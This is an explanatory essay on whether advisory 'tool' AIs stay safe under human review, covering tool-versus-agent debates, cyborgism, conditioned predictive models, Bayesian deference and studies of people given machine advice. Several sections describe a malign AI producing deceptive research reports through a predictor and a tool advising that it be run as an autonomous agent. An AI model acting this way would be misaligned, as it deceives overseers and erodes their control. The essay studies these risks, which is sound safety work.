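Some searches can be summarised briefly. A grandmaster may be able to explain the pawn move by saying that it keeps a knight off a good square, and a strong player can then apply this to similar positions, as Hills requires of someone who understands. People can also check some plans without understanding them. Yudkowsky mentions that it took about thirty years of research to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, but anyone given the 20 moves for a particular cube can make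 them and see whether the colours line up. A plan for a safe superintelligence may allow neither a short explanation nor this kind of check, because there is no mature theory to draw the explanation from and nobody can try out the plan and undo it if it fails.

Yudkowsky argued that requiring plans to be understandable moves the problem into the explanation. If the program picks the explanation that will bring the user's beliefs closest to the truth, it must model the user's mind and choose words for their effect on it. If it picks the one that will leave the user happiest, it will favour pleasing explanations whether or not they are true. In both cases the program chooses its output for its effect on a person, which was the worry about agents.

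Karnofsky answered that developers have often made complicated software comprehensible by giving it a good interface. He and Yudkowsky discussed the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict customers' film ratings, a system that blended 107 algorithms. Yudkowsky expected its predictions to be hard to explain. Karnofsky's intuition was that its developers had good ways to explain them and had used these to improve the system. Even if he was right, the developers had built the system themselves and could compare its predictions with millions of real ratings, and a safety team would have neither advantage with a new kind of plan.

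Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not made much progress in specifying what a person's approval adds to an AI's suggestion. A rough answer is that the approval is worth as much as the person's chance of rejecting a bad suggestion, so a driver who knows the area adds a good deal to Google Maps' directions.

### Whether a tool would stay a tool

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that people will not be content with tools for long, partly because human review limits speed. If a person's review takes up half the time a process needs, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its speed. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, and it means that the faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer.

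Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to gather and how long to think about each problem should learn more from the same resources. It can also refrain from acting when acting wouldn't help, so it should do at least as well as a tool. However, much of what language models can do comes from predicting enormous fixed collections of text. A predictor can evidently become very capable without choosing its data, even if an agent built around it gets more done.

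The economic argument has held up well. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it again in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that companies are trying to build agents because users want agents, and that training models to be more effective tends to make them more agent-like anyway.

A tool might even recommend that its user run it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else the person has, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. The tool could give this answer without any deception or desire for autonomy. A person who approved the plan because the last fifty had worked would be giving up the arrangement that made the tool safe.

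Branwen warns that even if a tool never becomes an agent, the more people use and trust it, the less they check its answers before acting on them. The essay illustrates this with "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program did most of the playing, and people picked from the moves it suggested. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now mostly prepare openings for the program before the game.

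Every game had a result, so chess players could discover that they had become a liability. Reviewers of safety plans would get few results, and might have no way to tell when they had stopped contributing. Karnofsky suggested that developers could stop having humans review particular steps in an AI's data collection once those steps clearly worked as intended. This is reasonable if someone has checked the steps independently. But a long record of approvals is weak evidence that the steps work, since rubber-stamping would produce the same record.

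### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (2023), a proposal developed with people at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the person much more of the work. It argues that research on better oracles is dangerous in itself. To answer hard questions reliably, an oracle must stick to the question, keep a long argument coherent, keep track of the real world and avoid mistakes. An AI that can do all this has most of what it needs to be an agent. *Cyborgism* proposes leaving these abilities out of the machine and having a person supply them.

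Cyborgism uses a base model, a language model trained only to continue text and not yet turned into an assistant. Base models wander off the subject and contradict themselves. Its proponents see this as useful, because such a model will follow any line of thought, accept any premise and start afresh whenever the user wants. The person provides the goals and the long-term plan, and is supposed to be the only one directing the work.

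Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who describes working this way, built a program called Loom to do it. The user writes the beginning of a text, and the model produces several continuations. The user picks one, perhaps edits a few words, and asks for continuations of that. The user usually chooses again within a paragraph. Loom saves the rejected branches so the user can return to them. Janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time but sometimes a hundred or more, and the largest resulting tree ran to about 10,000 pages.

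The person contributes mostly by selecting continuations. Choosing one of five supplies about 2.3 bits of information, and choosing one of a hundred supplies about 6.6, while the paragraph itself may contain several hundred bits. Small choices at the right points can still determine where a text goes. Janus reports being able to steer the text anywhere without writing a word, but also found this control mysterious and got far more out of the system than seemed to go in.

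Whether the selection helps depends on whether the person understands the subject. Suppose that one continuation in twenty contains an error that makes the argument look neater, and that the model offers five independent continuations at each step. Someone who can recognize these errors will have to accept one only if all five continuations contain one, which happens about three times in ten million. Someone who can't recognize them, and picks whatever looks neatest, will choose an error whenever any of the five contains one. This happens 23% of the time, compared with 5% if they picked at random, and it happens more often the more continuations the model offers.

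The authors list three ways the plan could fail:

- **It might not help.** Most of the evidence is anecdotal, and developers could spend their time on tools that nobody needs. Janus says that GPT-3, the model used, had not been a massive direct help with safety research, though working with it taught Janus a lot about how language models behave.
- **It might produce agents after all.** Nearly every way to make a system more useful seems to involve letting it do more of the steering. The records of people steering a model would also be ideal data for training a machine to do it.
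- **It might speed up the wrong research.** People who want to make AI more powerful could use the same methods. The authors think this is where things are most likely to go wrong, and they are prepared to keep tools private or abandon the project.

They also recognize a danger closer to rubber-stamping. Nobody has a precise account of what it means for the person to be the source of the system's goals, so researchers might build a system whose goals only appear to come from the person.

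According to one commenter, the most fundamental objection to the plan is that nobody knows how to say whether a person retains control over the cyborg they have become part of. Someone replying in the thread agreed that the question was critical, since the whole point was to keep people fully in control. Another commenter doubted that a failure would look like a struggle between person and machine, and thought the pair might instead end up pursuing something neither had wanted alone. A later commenter supported the plan but said it was false to claim without qualification that the human does the steering, because some of it happens inside the model as it writes.

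Users may find it hard to tell when they are rubber-stamping a model's output. One user described feeling no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, as a player can come to feel that a game character is part of them. Janus had felt the same and designed interfaces to encourage it. Someone in this state would struggle to separate the conclusions they had reached themselves from those they had merely accepted from the model. Janus says that seeing several continuations at once helps a little, because it reminds users that the model could just as easily have written something else.

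A person can also control a model without understanding its output. They might steer it exactly where they want and get an elegant argument for a conclusion they already favoured, but be unable to tell whether the argument is sound.

Other commenters doubted that the method could compete, since the person's share of the work limits the overall speedup here too (Amdahl's law). One reader would be very surprised if the real gain reached even 50%. A more favourable reader pointed out that many plans for using AI in safety research hide the hard part inside the AI, while this one leaves it with people. Both comments are about people doing the hard part themselves, which gives them a good chance of understanding the result but keeps them from going much faster than they can think.

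### Conditioned predictors

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) also start with a language model that predicts text, but they want it to produce finished research. They treat the model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" would show, where the cameras are whatever process collects its training text. Conditioning means telling the model that the cameras have shown one thing and asking what else they would show. For example, researchers could give the model the web address and date of a report published on an AI safety forum in 2050 and have it fill in the text.

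Predicted people then do the reasoning. In the world the model predicts, researchers spend years forming hypotheses, running experiments and abandoning bad ideas. The real team receives only what those researchers would have published. Even the evidence is a prediction, because a report's results section would contain the model's best guess at the results of experiments nobody has run. The team chooses the condition, reads the report and decides whether to believe it.

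Hubinger and colleagues show that a predictor's output depends heavily on the text it is conditioned on. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research nonprofit, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution and began to outline it. The new heading made a different kind of document more likely without giving the model any new knowledge of AI safety. A document that claims to solve a problem is much easier to predict than an actual solution.

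The researchers could add further conditions, such as signed expert endorsements of the report, to rule out jokes and fiction. Readers should be careful with these endorsements because no expert has examined the report the team is reading. The endorsements appear because the team asked for a world that contained them.

The most serious danger is that the predicted author may be a malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning a model on an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would have been human, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a machine. Similarly, the better the research a team asks for, the less likely the model is to predict that a person wrote it.

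Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the possibility that a malign superintelligence already exists and would fake whatever the team asks to see. If the team asks for a modest result that human researchers have a 1 in 10 chance of producing, the model gives about a 99% probability that people wrote the report. If the team asks for a full solution that human researchers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing in time, the model gives odds of ten to one that the superintelligence wrote it. The model could produce a deceptive report just by predicting what such an author would write to fool its readers, without being malicious or especially intelligent itself.

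One of the many remedies the paper considers is to accept only proofs that a computer can check, so that readers don't have to trust the author. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that researchers don't know how to formally verify most of the outputs they would want, and that a malign author might exploit flaws in the checker or influence whoever reads the proof. For most of the paper, they assume that reading a malign author's work is always fatal, so careful reading cannot be the safeguard.

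Another remedy is to condition on events that would hold back AI development, even a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. The team would then be reading research from a very different world, and would have to decide which of the research's assumptions held in its own.

The team could also ask for many short pieces of research, each of which people might plausibly have produced. It can't feed one piece back to the model to produce the next, because a pile of research that appears overnight is itself suspicious. Real people might therefore have to do more of the reasoning by fitting the pieces together themselves. More pieces also bring more risk. If each has an independent 1% chance of coming from a deceptive AI, the team can expect one such piece in its first hundred.

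Scientist AI avoids part of this problem by separating claims from facts. But a conditioned predictor's report would be much easier to learn from than Deep Blue's search tree, because it imitates writing that people produced for other people, with definitions, examples and an argument in a sensible order. If the report proved too hard, the team could ask for a textbook.

Hubinger and colleagues think that careful conditioning could safely elicit slightly superhuman abilities from a predictor, but not arbitrarily high ones. Their most cautious option is to ask only for work that a human would be likely to produce anyway. Readers would have the best chance of understanding such work, because people in their own field could have written it. It would save them time, but it would not give them answers that only a superhuman predictor could find.

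## One safety question worked through with numbers

When a predictor is much better than the people who review its answers, they can sensibly approve those answers without much thought. A short calculation about the team's design shows when this is true and what the downsides are. Nobody has measured how well people judge designs for superintelligent systems, so the numbers are only illustrative.

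### When to adopt the predictor's number

Philosophers have a rule for deferring to an expert's probability. If the expert is calibrated, and the expert's probability already takes account of everything a person knows, then the person's own probability should equal it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, writes the rule as a formula, adapting the terminology of the philosopher Haim Gaifman (1988):

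P(*H* | the expert's probabilities are P′) = P′(*H*)

Here *P* stands for the person's own probabilities and *H* for any statement in the expert's field. For example, Elga's probability of rain, given that the local forecaster puts it at 60%, is also 60%.

Calibration alone is not enough, because a person may know something that the expert does not. In Elga's example, someone has been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives a 5% chance of rain. That person should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding. The right-hand side of the formula then becomes P′(*H* | *X*), where *X* is the person's extra information.

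With a predictor, people can often put *X* in the query. If an engineer remembers a strange test run, the team can add the log to the context and ask again. If the answer is still 0.98, then under the rule the test run gives the engineer no reason to believe anything else. In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow calls evidence "admissible" if a person should keep deferring after learning it. The log is now admissible. People who put everything they know into the query have nothing left to add except hunches they can't put into words and doubts about the predictor itself.

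Those doubts can matter a good deal. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would believe a forecaster who predicted snow, but not one who predicted a rain of eggplants, and he notes that people can't be certain they have picked a good adviser. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor is useless on designs like this one, and that if it is, the design is as likely to be unsafe as safe. An answer of 0.98 then leaves the team's probability at about 0.975, and even an answer of 1 would raise it only to 0.995. If the team's doubt were above about 6%, an answer of 0.98 would leave its probability below 0.95.

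A predictor can have known faults and still deserve to make the decision. The essay *Local Trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident. When she says 75%, the best estimate is 70%. People who hear her forecast should correct it. But if they have to choose in advance between letting Alice decide and deciding without her forecast, they should let her decide. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of preference to define deference. You defer to an expert if you would prefer to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own. The paper adopts this definition because the usual formula fails for experts who are not certain that they deserve deference.

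### When an objection changes the decision

The laboratory approves a design only if its probability of being safe is at least 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. In effect, the laboratory treats approving an unsafe design as 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. A reviewer who has worked with the prototype also forms an impression of each design, based on experience that nobody has managed to put into the query. The reviewer flags 75% of unsafe designs and 25% of safe ones.

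A flag is three times as likely if the design is unsafe, so it cuts the odds of safety to a third. The absence of a flag triples them. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying odds becomes adding:

log-odds after a flag = log-odds from the predictor + log(0.25 / 0.75)

In natural log-odds, an answer of 0.98 is 3.89. The flag subtracts 1.10, leaving 2.79, just below the 2.94 needed for approval.

| Predictor's answer | Odds of safety | If the reviewer flags the design | If the reviewer does not |
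|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 0.57, reject | 0.92, reject |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 0.75, reject | 0.96, approve |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | 0.94, reject | 0.99, approve |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 0.97, approve | 0.997, approve |

The reviewer affects the outcome only when the predictor's answer is between about 0.864 and 0.983. Above that range, the laboratory should approve a design even if the reviewer finds something very worrying, so a reviewer who knows this in advance has no reason to examine the design.

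When the answer is 0.99, rejecting a design because the expert reviewer is worried would be worse than ignoring the worry. Out of 1,000 such designs, ten are unsafe. The reviewer would flag seven or eight of these, along with about 248 safe ones, so the laboratory would lose 33 safe designs for each unsafe one it stopped, which is more than the limit of 19 it has already set.

At a 0.98 probability of safety, the reviewer flags 15 of the 20 unsafe designs in a thousand and 245 of the 980 safe ones, or about 16 safe designs for each unsafe one. Heeding the flags is still slightly better than ignoring them. If losing a safe design counts as a loss of 1 and approving an unsafe one as a loss of 19, the laboratory loses 340 per thousand designs by heeding the flags and 380 by ignoring them. Each review reduces the loss by 0.04 on average, so the laboratory should skip review if it costs more than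 4% of a safe design's value.

A more accurate reviewer would keep affecting decisions for longer as the predictor improves. To overturn an answer of 0.99, a reviewer has to flag unsafe designs more than 5.2 times as often as safe ones. For an answer of 0.999, the ratio has to be above about 53, so a reviewer who catches 75% of unsafe designs could raise false alarms on at most 1.4% of safe ones. Reviewers can therefore stop affecting the outcome just because the predictor improves, without getting any worse at their jobs.

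All this assumes that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the predictor's. Among safe designs, a flag must be equally likely whatever probability the predictor gave, and the same must be true among unsafe designs. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain why independence matters using a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it 20 times, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15. Multiplying their probabilities for each possible bias, then rescaling the results so they add up to one, gives the same answer as combining all 40 tosses, whereas averaging the probabilities does not. Multiplication is one of the rules that Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) developed for learning from other people's opinions in *Updating on the Credences of Others*.

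Multiplying the odds works in the coin example because the tosses are separate and neither person started out favouring any particular bias. If people start from the same background information, multiplying their odds counts it twice. For example, if nine in ten designs of this type are safe, a reviewer who has found nothing of interest gives odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these by the predictor's 49 to 1 gives 441 to 1, although the reviewer has added no evidence. The laboratory has to divide out the shared 9 to 1, which brings the odds back to 49 to 1. Similarly, if the reviewer's objection comes entirely from a design document that was already in the query, and the predictor made good use of it, the odds should stay at 49 to 1 and the laboratory should approve the design.

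The laboratory also has to know how often the reviewer is right about the designs that the predictor rates as safe, which can differ from the reviewer's overall accuracy. For example, a reviewer might be 95% sure that each of 100 designs is unsafe, and be right about 95 of them. If the predictor rated only the other five as safe, the reviewer would be wrong every time the two disagreed.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general for yes-or-no judgements. Unless somebody is completely certain, any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities can do worse than the least accurate participant, except the rule of always following the same participant. They suggest learning from records of how people and machines do on the same cases. For safety reviews, this requires finding out which designs were really unsafe.

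### What calibration hides

Suppose the predictor has given 1,000 answers of 0.98 and 20 of them were wrong. At that level it is perfectly calibrated. But all 20 errors may be among 40 questions about a new kind of design. The predictor would then have been right every time about familiar designs and only half the time about new ones. People who can tell new designs from familiar ones have information that the 0.98 does not reflect, so the deference rule doesn't require them to adopt it. For a new design, their probability should be about 0.5.

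A laboratory could easily miss this. If it checks 50 answers at random, it will find no error about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). If it finds exactly one, that is what it would expect from the 0.98. But if someone suspects the new designs and checks ten of those 40 answers, on average five will be wrong, and the chance of finding no error is about 1 in 4,600. These ten checks are far more likely to reveal the problem than 50 random ones, but to choose them somebody has to understand the designs well enough to see that these 40 belong together.

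Standard methods for correcting a model's confidence won't find the problem either. As *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out, these methods treat all answers with the same score alike, even when some are much less reliable than others. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of many, possibly overlapping, groups of questions. In an example from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), if medicine is one of the groups, users can trust the scores on average across medical questions. But developers have to name the groups and have enough known outcomes in each, and they can't do either for a kind of system nobody has thought of yet.

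Clustered errors are avoidable, since a good predictor should give lower probabilities when the evidence is thin. But a laboratory can't tell from a good overall record whether the predictor does this.

Small doubts also add up when a team breaks a question into parts, as in a long explanation. Suppose a design is safe only if ten claims are all true, and each has a probability of 0.98, which is above the 0.95 threshold. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.82, and even three of them together fall below 0.95. If they are not independent, the probability that all ten are true could be anything from 0.80, if no two claims are ever false together, to 0.98, if the claims are always all true or all false. The team can't work out this probability from ten separate answers, but it can ask the predictor for it directly.

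### How a careful reviewer stops checking

A reviewer may start out checking everything and stop for good reasons. Suppose that after *n* checks without an error, the reviewer estimates the chance that the next answer is wrong as 1/(*n* + 2), which follows from Bayes' theorem if the reviewer began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. Suppose also that missing an error is as bad as having to do 100 checks, and that a check always finds any error.

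Checking is worthwhile as long as its expected benefit, 100/(*n* + 2), is greater than 1. After 98 clean answers it equals 1. After 99, the estimated error rate is 1 in 101 and the expected benefit is just below 1, so the reviewer stops checking. Since only a check can reveal an error, the reviewer learns nothing further, and the estimate stays at 1 in 101 whatever the predictor does.

In the earlier example, if the 40 questions about new designs come last, the reviewer stops long before reaching them. That saves 901 checks but misses 20 errors, which together are as bad as 2,000 extra checks. Even if the errors were spread evenly, a predictor that is wrong 2% of the time would have about a 14% chance of getting its first 99 answers right, and the reviewer would then stop. Each error the reviewer finds delays stopping by 100 answers, but about one reviewer in five would still stop before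 the end, even though checking every answer would be worth twice the effort.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, uses a more general version of the same estimate in a model of how people learn while using an AI assistant. After *n* verdicts, of which *m* were right, a person's estimate of the assistant's reliability is

(*κρ*₀ + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*)

where *ρ*₀ is the reliability the person was told to expect and *κ* is the number of verdicts that this statement counts for. The reviewer's estimate is the case in which *ρ*₀ is one half and *κ* is 2. The formula also shows how a warning wears off. If people hear that an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and give this the weight of 20 verdicts, then 180 correct verdicts will bring their estimate of the error rate down to 1%. Trattner's learners are better off than the reviewer in one respect: they receive a correct explanation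 after every case, so they find out about the assistant's errors even when they haven't checked.

This reviewer may be too short-sighted, since checking an answer also helps them learn how good the predictor is. The same issue arises in pricing. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who doesn't know which of two demand curves is correct and always sets the price with the highest expected immediate profit. In one example the curves cross at a price of 1, where half of customers buy under either curve, so the seller can't use sales at that price to tell which curve is correct. A seller whose prices settle there stops learning. The paper shows that modified policies perform much better, but it also reports a 1974 result by Michael Rothschild that even a seller who follows an optimal policy may never learn the truth. So a far-sighted reviewer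 would keep checking past 99 answers, but might still stop.

The obvious remedy is to keep checking a few answers at random. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that checks every answer below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. If the method spot-checks one answer in twenty, it counts each error it finds there as twenty, to allow for those it probably missed, and raises the threshold. In the example, spot-checking at that rate would give the reviewer about a 64% chance of checking at least one of the 20 wrong answers.

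Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape checking will differ from its target by at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / (expected number of errors)

where *γ* is the probability of a spot check and *η* controls how quickly the threshold moves. Checking one answer in twenty makes 1/*γ* equal to 20. With only 20 errors the limit is therefore above 1, and it guarantees nothing, because a share can't be more than 1 anyway. They acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, and offer a different measure for such cases. A very good predictor is one whose errors are rare, so the laboratory would have to wait a long time for assurance that its spot checks work.

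Reviewers also see what their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. They learn the truth about the AI only by checking. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them a weaker and overly favourable impression of the AI. An index of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when seeing others skip the check made people more inclined to skip it too. Making checking visible reversed the rise. Biswas presents the simulation as a way to isolate mechanisms, so the effect sizes mean little. However, Trattner cites earlier research in which real people monitored automated aids less once the aids had proved reliable.

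### If the answers are right anyway

For a single, well-chosen question, an advocate of deference would be right to say that rubber-stamping doesn't matter if the answers are right. A team that approves a thousand safe designs without reading them ends up with the same designs as a team that studied each one, and gets them sooner. At 0.99, the reviewer in the example has nothing to add, and making the laboratory heed the flags would do more harm than good.

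But reviews that could not change a decision individually may change it together. Suppose that several designs share a component, so that either all of them are safe or none is, and the predictor gives a 0.99 probability that they are safe. If the reviewer flags one design, the odds that they are safe fall from 99:1 to 33:1, and the laboratory should still approve. If the reviewer flags a second design for independent reasons, the odds fall to 11:1, a probability of about 0.92, and the laboratory should reject them all. If the reviewer stopped reading because each review seemed pointless, nobody will notice what the designs have in common.

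People who defer to the predictor may also stop asking better questions. The predictor gives a 0.98 probability that the system will take no covert action in its first year. If the team also asked how likely the system is to do no serious harm of any kind in ten years, the answer might be 0.85, and the team would reject the design.

Checking is one way people learn what to ask. Trattner gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise regularly, when the only trial was in trained athletes. Someone who works out what is wrong with the evidence learns to ask whether the people studied are the people the claim is about, and can ask this again on other subjects, while someone who copies the assistant's verdict learns only about one drink. In Trattner's model, reading a correct explanation without doing the check teaches people only a small fraction of what the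 check would have. People may therefore learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know to be fallible. This prediction comes from theory and simulation, and Trattner expects it to be least plausible for novices, who learn well from worked examples.

Finally, the 0.95 threshold depends on a value judgement that approving an unsafe design is 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. If it were 999 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.999, and the laboratory should reject a design with a 0.99 probability of being safe. A predictor can estimate what would happen under either threshold, but people have to decide how much they care about each outcome. A committee that has not looked closely at a design for years can still choose a number, but it will have only a vague idea of the harm the threshold is supposed to prevent.

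## Radiologists, child-welfare screeners and cadets given machine advice

The reviewer in the worked example improved the laboratory's decisions only by knowing something that was not in the query. Many professionals already have information that their software lacks. A radiologist can read a patient's notes when the software is given only the X-ray, and a child-welfare worker hears what a caller says when the software is given only government records. If human reasoning can add anything to a good prediction, it should do so in these cases.

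### Radiologists who knew the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose patients from 324 past cases at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. For some patients they also saw an AI's probabilities for possible diseases, the clinical history, or both. The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use clinical history, which can matter a good deal to a diagnosis. For example, an opacity on the X-ray is probably pus if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without a cough.

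Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists took its probabilities into account, which narrowed the average gap between their answers and the AI's by 18%, but this did not make them significantly more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy significantly, reducing their average error by 4%.

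The average combines gains and losses. The AI's advice helped when it gave a very low probability of disease and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that the disease was absent. Someone who used advice correctly would never do worse on average with it, because they could always disregard it. The radiologists must therefore have combined the evidence wrongly.

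To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues looked at radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI, and fitted an equation to their answers:

log-odds with the AI = *b* × log(evidence from the AI) + *d* × log-odds without the AI

The evidence from the AI is the factor by which its answer should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who weighs everything correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so an AI answer worth a factor of ten multiplied the radiologists' odds by only about 1.8. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

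The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, and this error caused the harm. Underweighting can't explain the harm, because a person who moves only part of the way in the right direction still gains something.

Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI gives 40%. Taken alone, the AI's 40% is evidence of disease, because it is twice the usual rate and multiplies the odds by about 2.7. But the AI's answer reflects the same shadow that the radiologist has already counted, so the right answer is probably between 40% and 60%. A radiologist who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence would instead raise their estimate to 80% if they gave it full weight, or to about 65% with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.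 When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists they studied raised their own estimates on average, though correct use of the advice would have lowered them.

In this example, underweighting the AI limits the error. Persuading the radiologist to trust it more, without mentioning the overlap, would make the answer worse.

The experiment's results show how good advice can fail to reduce error overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI reduced the average error by 0.095 in the 25% of cases where treating its prediction as independent evidence implied a shift in the right direction that was not too large. It increased the error by 0.032 in the 52% where the implied shift was in the right direction but too large, and by 0.042 in the 23% where it was in the wrong direction. Weighted by frequency, the gains total 0.024 and the losses 0.026.

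Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case. For one common finding, if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI should decide the others alone. They conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". This is evidence against deferring to the AI on everything, because radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. It is also evidence against the usual compromise of showing a person the AI's answer and letting them decide. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI advice.

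People might learn to use the AI's output better with practice. The participants had seen fifty example cases with that output before they started, but the experiment did not test whether months of practice or feedback would correct their errors. About 48% of them did better with the AI than without it. Research that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who benefits, but that people who judge their own accuracy more realistically gain more.

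### Child-welfare screeners with a faulty score

The radiologists' AI worked as its developers intended, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers see what experienced staff do when a machine's answer is wrong.

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a screener decides whether to send the case for investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave the screener a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child was to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Because some database queries wrongly returned zeros, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones.

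Screeners overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. The difference was much larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation and about 30% of the others. Of the cases they sent, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

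Besides the score, the screeners knew what the caller had said and could look the family up in the county's records, which held hundreds of items and had the right figures even when the tool received zeros. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. Even without suspecting a fault, anyone who weighed the call and the records alongside the score would have investigated more of the underestimated cases, because those cases looked worse.

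The tool showed a number without any reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if it had shown its inputs, screeners might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. A predictor's explanation trace could likewise help people find a mistake, or they might read it instead of the evidence because it is easier.

Two years later, the same researchers were more cautious in a longer paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They found only 41 cases with a mistaken flag, so the 43% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and its difference from 34% may be due to chance. There were even hints that mistaken flags led screeners to investigate families unnecessarily. The fault also affected some kinds of case more than others, which makes comparisons harder. But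 they still found evidence that screeners caught scores that were too low. A plausible reason for the difference is that screeners could investigate a low-scoring family without asking anyone, but had to persuade a supervisor to drop a flagged one.

Screeners in Allegheny County took the tool's advice into account. Fogliato and colleagues found that after the tool arrived, the share of cases sent for investigation rose from 65% to 77% among those that deserved a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. Ignoring the tool would have avoided its mistakes but also lost whatever it got right. The score still left room for personal judgement. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior screeners in the county investigated more often than junior ones when the cases and displayed scores were similar.

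Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, came closer to ignoring their tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment. The team could see a risk score in some of these meetings, but the study found only two decisions that changed in response to a high score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, but when a score differed from their own view, they said this was because the tool relied too heavily on the family's history or lacked context.

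Those are reasonable objections, and the Allegheny screeners did well by using context that their tool lacked. But if people raise such objections mainly when they dislike the score, they can't use it to correct their own mistakes. Their team looks independent and would catch a faulty score, but it gets little benefit when the score is right.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

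The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed. The third row of the table adjusts for age, sex, practice results, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
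| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

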